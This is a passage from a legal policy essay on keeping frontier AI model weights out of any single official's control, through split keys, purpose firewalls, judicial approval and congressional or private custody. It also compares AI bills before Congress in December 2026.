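ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, protects a backup of the internet's most important directory key in a similar way. Seven people from different countries each hold part of what is needed to restore it, and any five parts are enough.

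In the example, *s* would be the key that decrypts the model's weights. If the two dismissed members keep their shares, the other three cannot open the file, even if the president orders it. But the law has to specify what happens to those shares. If they pass automatically to the next occupant of the seat, an unlawful acting member could use one. If the members destroy them, nobody can ever decrypt that copy. Giving a spare share to someone outside the board would solve this, but the spare would be an obvious target for theft.

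The scheme is strongest if some holders work outside the federal government, perhaps at a university or for a state governor, but those holders are in a weaker legal position. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. One reason Justice Antonin Scalia gave was that using officers outside the president's control would weaken the unity of the executive. A governor who volunteers avoids the main problem in *Printz*, but not this objection about executive unity. Even if cryptography makes a holder's refusal effective, a court might still order her to cooperate or let prosecutors charge her for refusing.

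Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt them, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep decrypted data in a sealed area and release it only to approved software, so engineers could require approval from four key holders for every session. That would shift much of the trust from the key holders to the chip's manufacturer and the people who maintain the machines. It also would not protect a second copy at the developer's own data center.

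### Firewalls between security help and use

Government agencies often get access to a model to test it or help guard it. A purpose limit would forbid them to use that access for anything else, whoever was in charge. The National Security Agency's director decides which models need special treatment under the June 2026 testing order, but the agency also breaks into foreign networks. A firewall would give the testers separate computers and a different boss from the people who run operations, and make it a crime to pass the testers' access to those people.

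Federal law already has limits of this kind. A 1998 statute makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer, and it requires employees who receive such a request to report it. Presidential immunity might now prevent prosecutors from using the statute against a president, but it would not protect an aide who carried the message.

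A legal limit on the purposes an asset may serve survives the firing of its custodian, because her successor would also break the law by obeying an order to violate it. An emergency is more dangerous because Congress may lift the limit. Federal law kept census answers confidential, but in March 1942 Congress let the government share them for the war effort. The next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress restored confidentiality after the war. A custody design can require the president to ask Congress to remove a protection, but it cannot protect people if Congress votes to do so.

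Somebody has to decide whether a request satisfies the limit. Congress could assign that decision to an inferior officer whom the president can't fire, but she probably couldn't have the last word. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that certain patent judges had too much power for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions, and it gave their agency's director the power to review them. By the same reasoning, the Secretary of Energy could overrule a custodian who refused to release a model. Her refusal would still be useful, because the secretary would have to sign the reversal, and Congress could require a copy.

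### Judges

The president cannot fire federal judges, who serve for life. Congress could require an agency to get a judge's approval before using a frontier model in certain ways, as agencies already must for much foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The chief justice chooses the surveillance court's eleven judges, who meet in secret and usually hear only from the government.

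The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has more influence than its rejection rate suggests. Critics call it a rubber stamp because it turned down only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. But its presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, the government substantially changed or withdrew about a quarter of its applications in response to the court's questions. Still, judges who hear only one side depend on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.

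The surveillance law handles emergencies better than a simple exception would, because the attorney general can approve surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. An agency could use a model against an intruder under the same rule, though a later refusal by the court would not undo what the model had already done.

Judges are well suited to decide whether an agency may search Americans' records, because that resembles issuing a warrant. They would have little law to apply to a cyberattack on a foreign army. The Constitution also limits them to deciding cases, which probably excludes approving military plans. A court could still check whether a statute permits the kind of operation proposed.

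Courts could also help stop a release. Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Neely is wary of letting a regulated company propose its own threshold. The bill's main attraction as a check on presidential power is that a department with a grudge against a developer would need evidence to block its model. The bill would not help with a model the government already uses, because Commerce is unlikely to sue the president on the public's behalf.

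### Custody in Congress

Congress has its own agencies, including the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Putting a model in one of these agencies would keep it away from the president's subordinates, but Congress could do less with the model than supporters of this arrangement might hope.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the head of that office, the comptroller general, calculate spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution. The Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer it can remove, because it would then control how the law is carried out. In 1991 the Court struck down a more direct form of congressional control. Congress had transferred Washington's airports to a regional authority on the condition that nine members of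 Congress could veto its main decisions. The Court held that the veto was unconstitutional whether it was executive or legislative, because members of Congress cannot exercise executive power and legislative acts must go through both houses and to the president, as *INS v. Chadha* requires.

A congressional office that had to approve each use of a model would have the same defect, as would a committee that held an essential share of the key. Congress has a much stronger claim to hold things that help it legislate and investigate. It could keep a duplicate of the access logs, which would make the president's order to delete them nearly pointless. It could also run its own copy of a model to check what an agency said about it.

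Putting an office in the legislative branch doesn't protect it if the president appoints its head. In May 2025 Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and named the deputy attorney general to act in her place. An office that held logs would be safer if congressional leaders chose its director.

### Leaving the model with a company

A private company can hold a model without raising any question about the president's removal power, since the president could never fire its engineers. The government can normally cancel federal contracts for convenience, but canceling gives it no right to the model's weights. To take them, it would need a statute, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills.

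However, the company may not want to resist. It needs government customers and export licenses, and other developers have seen from Anthropic's experience how refusing can hurt a company. If a request were secret, the company could also agree to it without voters or Congress finding out. Contract terms are weak protection for the public because the company and the government can change them. Congress could strengthen private custody by forbidding the company to help with certain uses and requiring it to report any request for one. The company could then tell the president that it had no choice. Its chief executive would still have the private access that made the takeover in Kastner's scenario possible, so the same logs and split keys would have to apply to him.

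### What the limits cost

Requiring more people to approve a request raises the chance that someone needed can't be reached. Suppose each of the five board members can be reached within an hour 90 percent of the time, and all of them would approve an urgent request. The board would still fail to get four votes in about 1 emergency in 12. With one seat vacant it would fail in about 1 in 3, and with two vacant it would always fail. If every member had an equally reachable alternate, a full board would fail in only about 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that people become unreachable independently, but an enemy planning an attack would try to make several unreachable at once. The alternates would also need Senate confirmation. Otherwise, the president could use them as acting members under another name.

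Deadlock can be deliberate. Two members who can block every release can demand unrelated concessions in return for their votes, and a Senate majority can leave seats empty to stop a program it could not defeat through legislation. The election commission's four-vote rule has often protected candidates of both parties from investigation, which some of its designers probably wanted. Similar deadlock on an AI board could leave a serious weakness in the country's networks unrepaired.

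Any publicly known delay is useful to an enemy. The president therefore needs authority to use the model defensively for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, without the board's approval. Congress could require him to report the use and could set the authority to expire automatically. It should also forbid him to renew the authority for the same incident without four board votes. He could still describe a second use as a new incident, so somebody outside his control has to be able to read the logs.

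Each of these designs would also invite a lawsuit. As with job protection, a court might strike down only the voting rule and leave the model under the president's sole control. Congress can prepare by specifying in the statute that if a court invalidates the rule, the board's power to release the model also ends and the government must return or delete its copy. Courts usually follow such clauses, though deletion would be hard to verify.

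### The bills of December 2026

The four main frontier AI proposals before Congress would all give most of the new authority to officials the president can dismiss.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a model | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The Commerce regulator, whose approval a release would need | New bill in the Senate |
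| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee the field | The statute itself would ban the systems | Bill introduced in September |

The first three have a similar structure, and Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on November 19. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, due process for companies and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require human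 oversight of AI research. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the secretary, a subordinate of the president, could halt a model without most of the standards meant to accompany that power.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service. It would require a license for the most advanced models, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Licensing would make officials answerable for each approval and give a firm legal basis to the department that shut off Fable 5 with a letter.

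FRONTIER is the mildest proposal and would set no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version on July 23, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would use private testers, so the evidence would be held by people the president cannot fire. But a regulator that decides which organizations qualify can also drop one whose findings it dislikes. In its June comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology said that government testers might be quicker and less dependent on the companies, noting that there are only about five frontier developers to test. It also warned that any testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and equipment. Government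 testers would, however, depend on the Secretary of Commerce for their jobs.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This preserves one check, because the president cannot dismiss a state attorney general who sues a developer. That check would not restrain the federal government's own use of a model, since states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

The Sanders proposal would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to a November article in *Reason*. If it bound federal agencies as firmly as companies, it would limit the president more than any rule about custody, because he could not misuse a system that nobody had built. But he could fire the secretary who would run the new department and presumably help decide which systems had the forbidden traits. Existing models would also remain, and could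 still be used for surveillance and cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on the proposal.

An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to government custody. It would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from an institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the plan could include nationalization. The Secretary of Energy would write the plan, and a president who disliked it could fire the secretary.

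Hashim and colleagues describe FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE as restricting the companies that make models without limiting what the president may do with a model. The July version of FRONTIER defines a frontier developer as an entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An agency that only runs another entity's model would not meet this definition, so the developer's duties would not apply to it.

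Separate legislation covers limits on government use. Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced on June 8, would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and set rules for surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Congress has already included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI in the 2026 version of the annual defense bill, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports.

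SAFE most needs its own limit, because it would place federal evaluators inside every frontier developer, close to the weights. A single section could bar them from copying a model, running it for another agency, or sharing what they learn about attacking foreign or domestic networks, except to get a weakness fixed. *Slaughter* would not block this limit, because it would not depend on protecting anyone from being fired.
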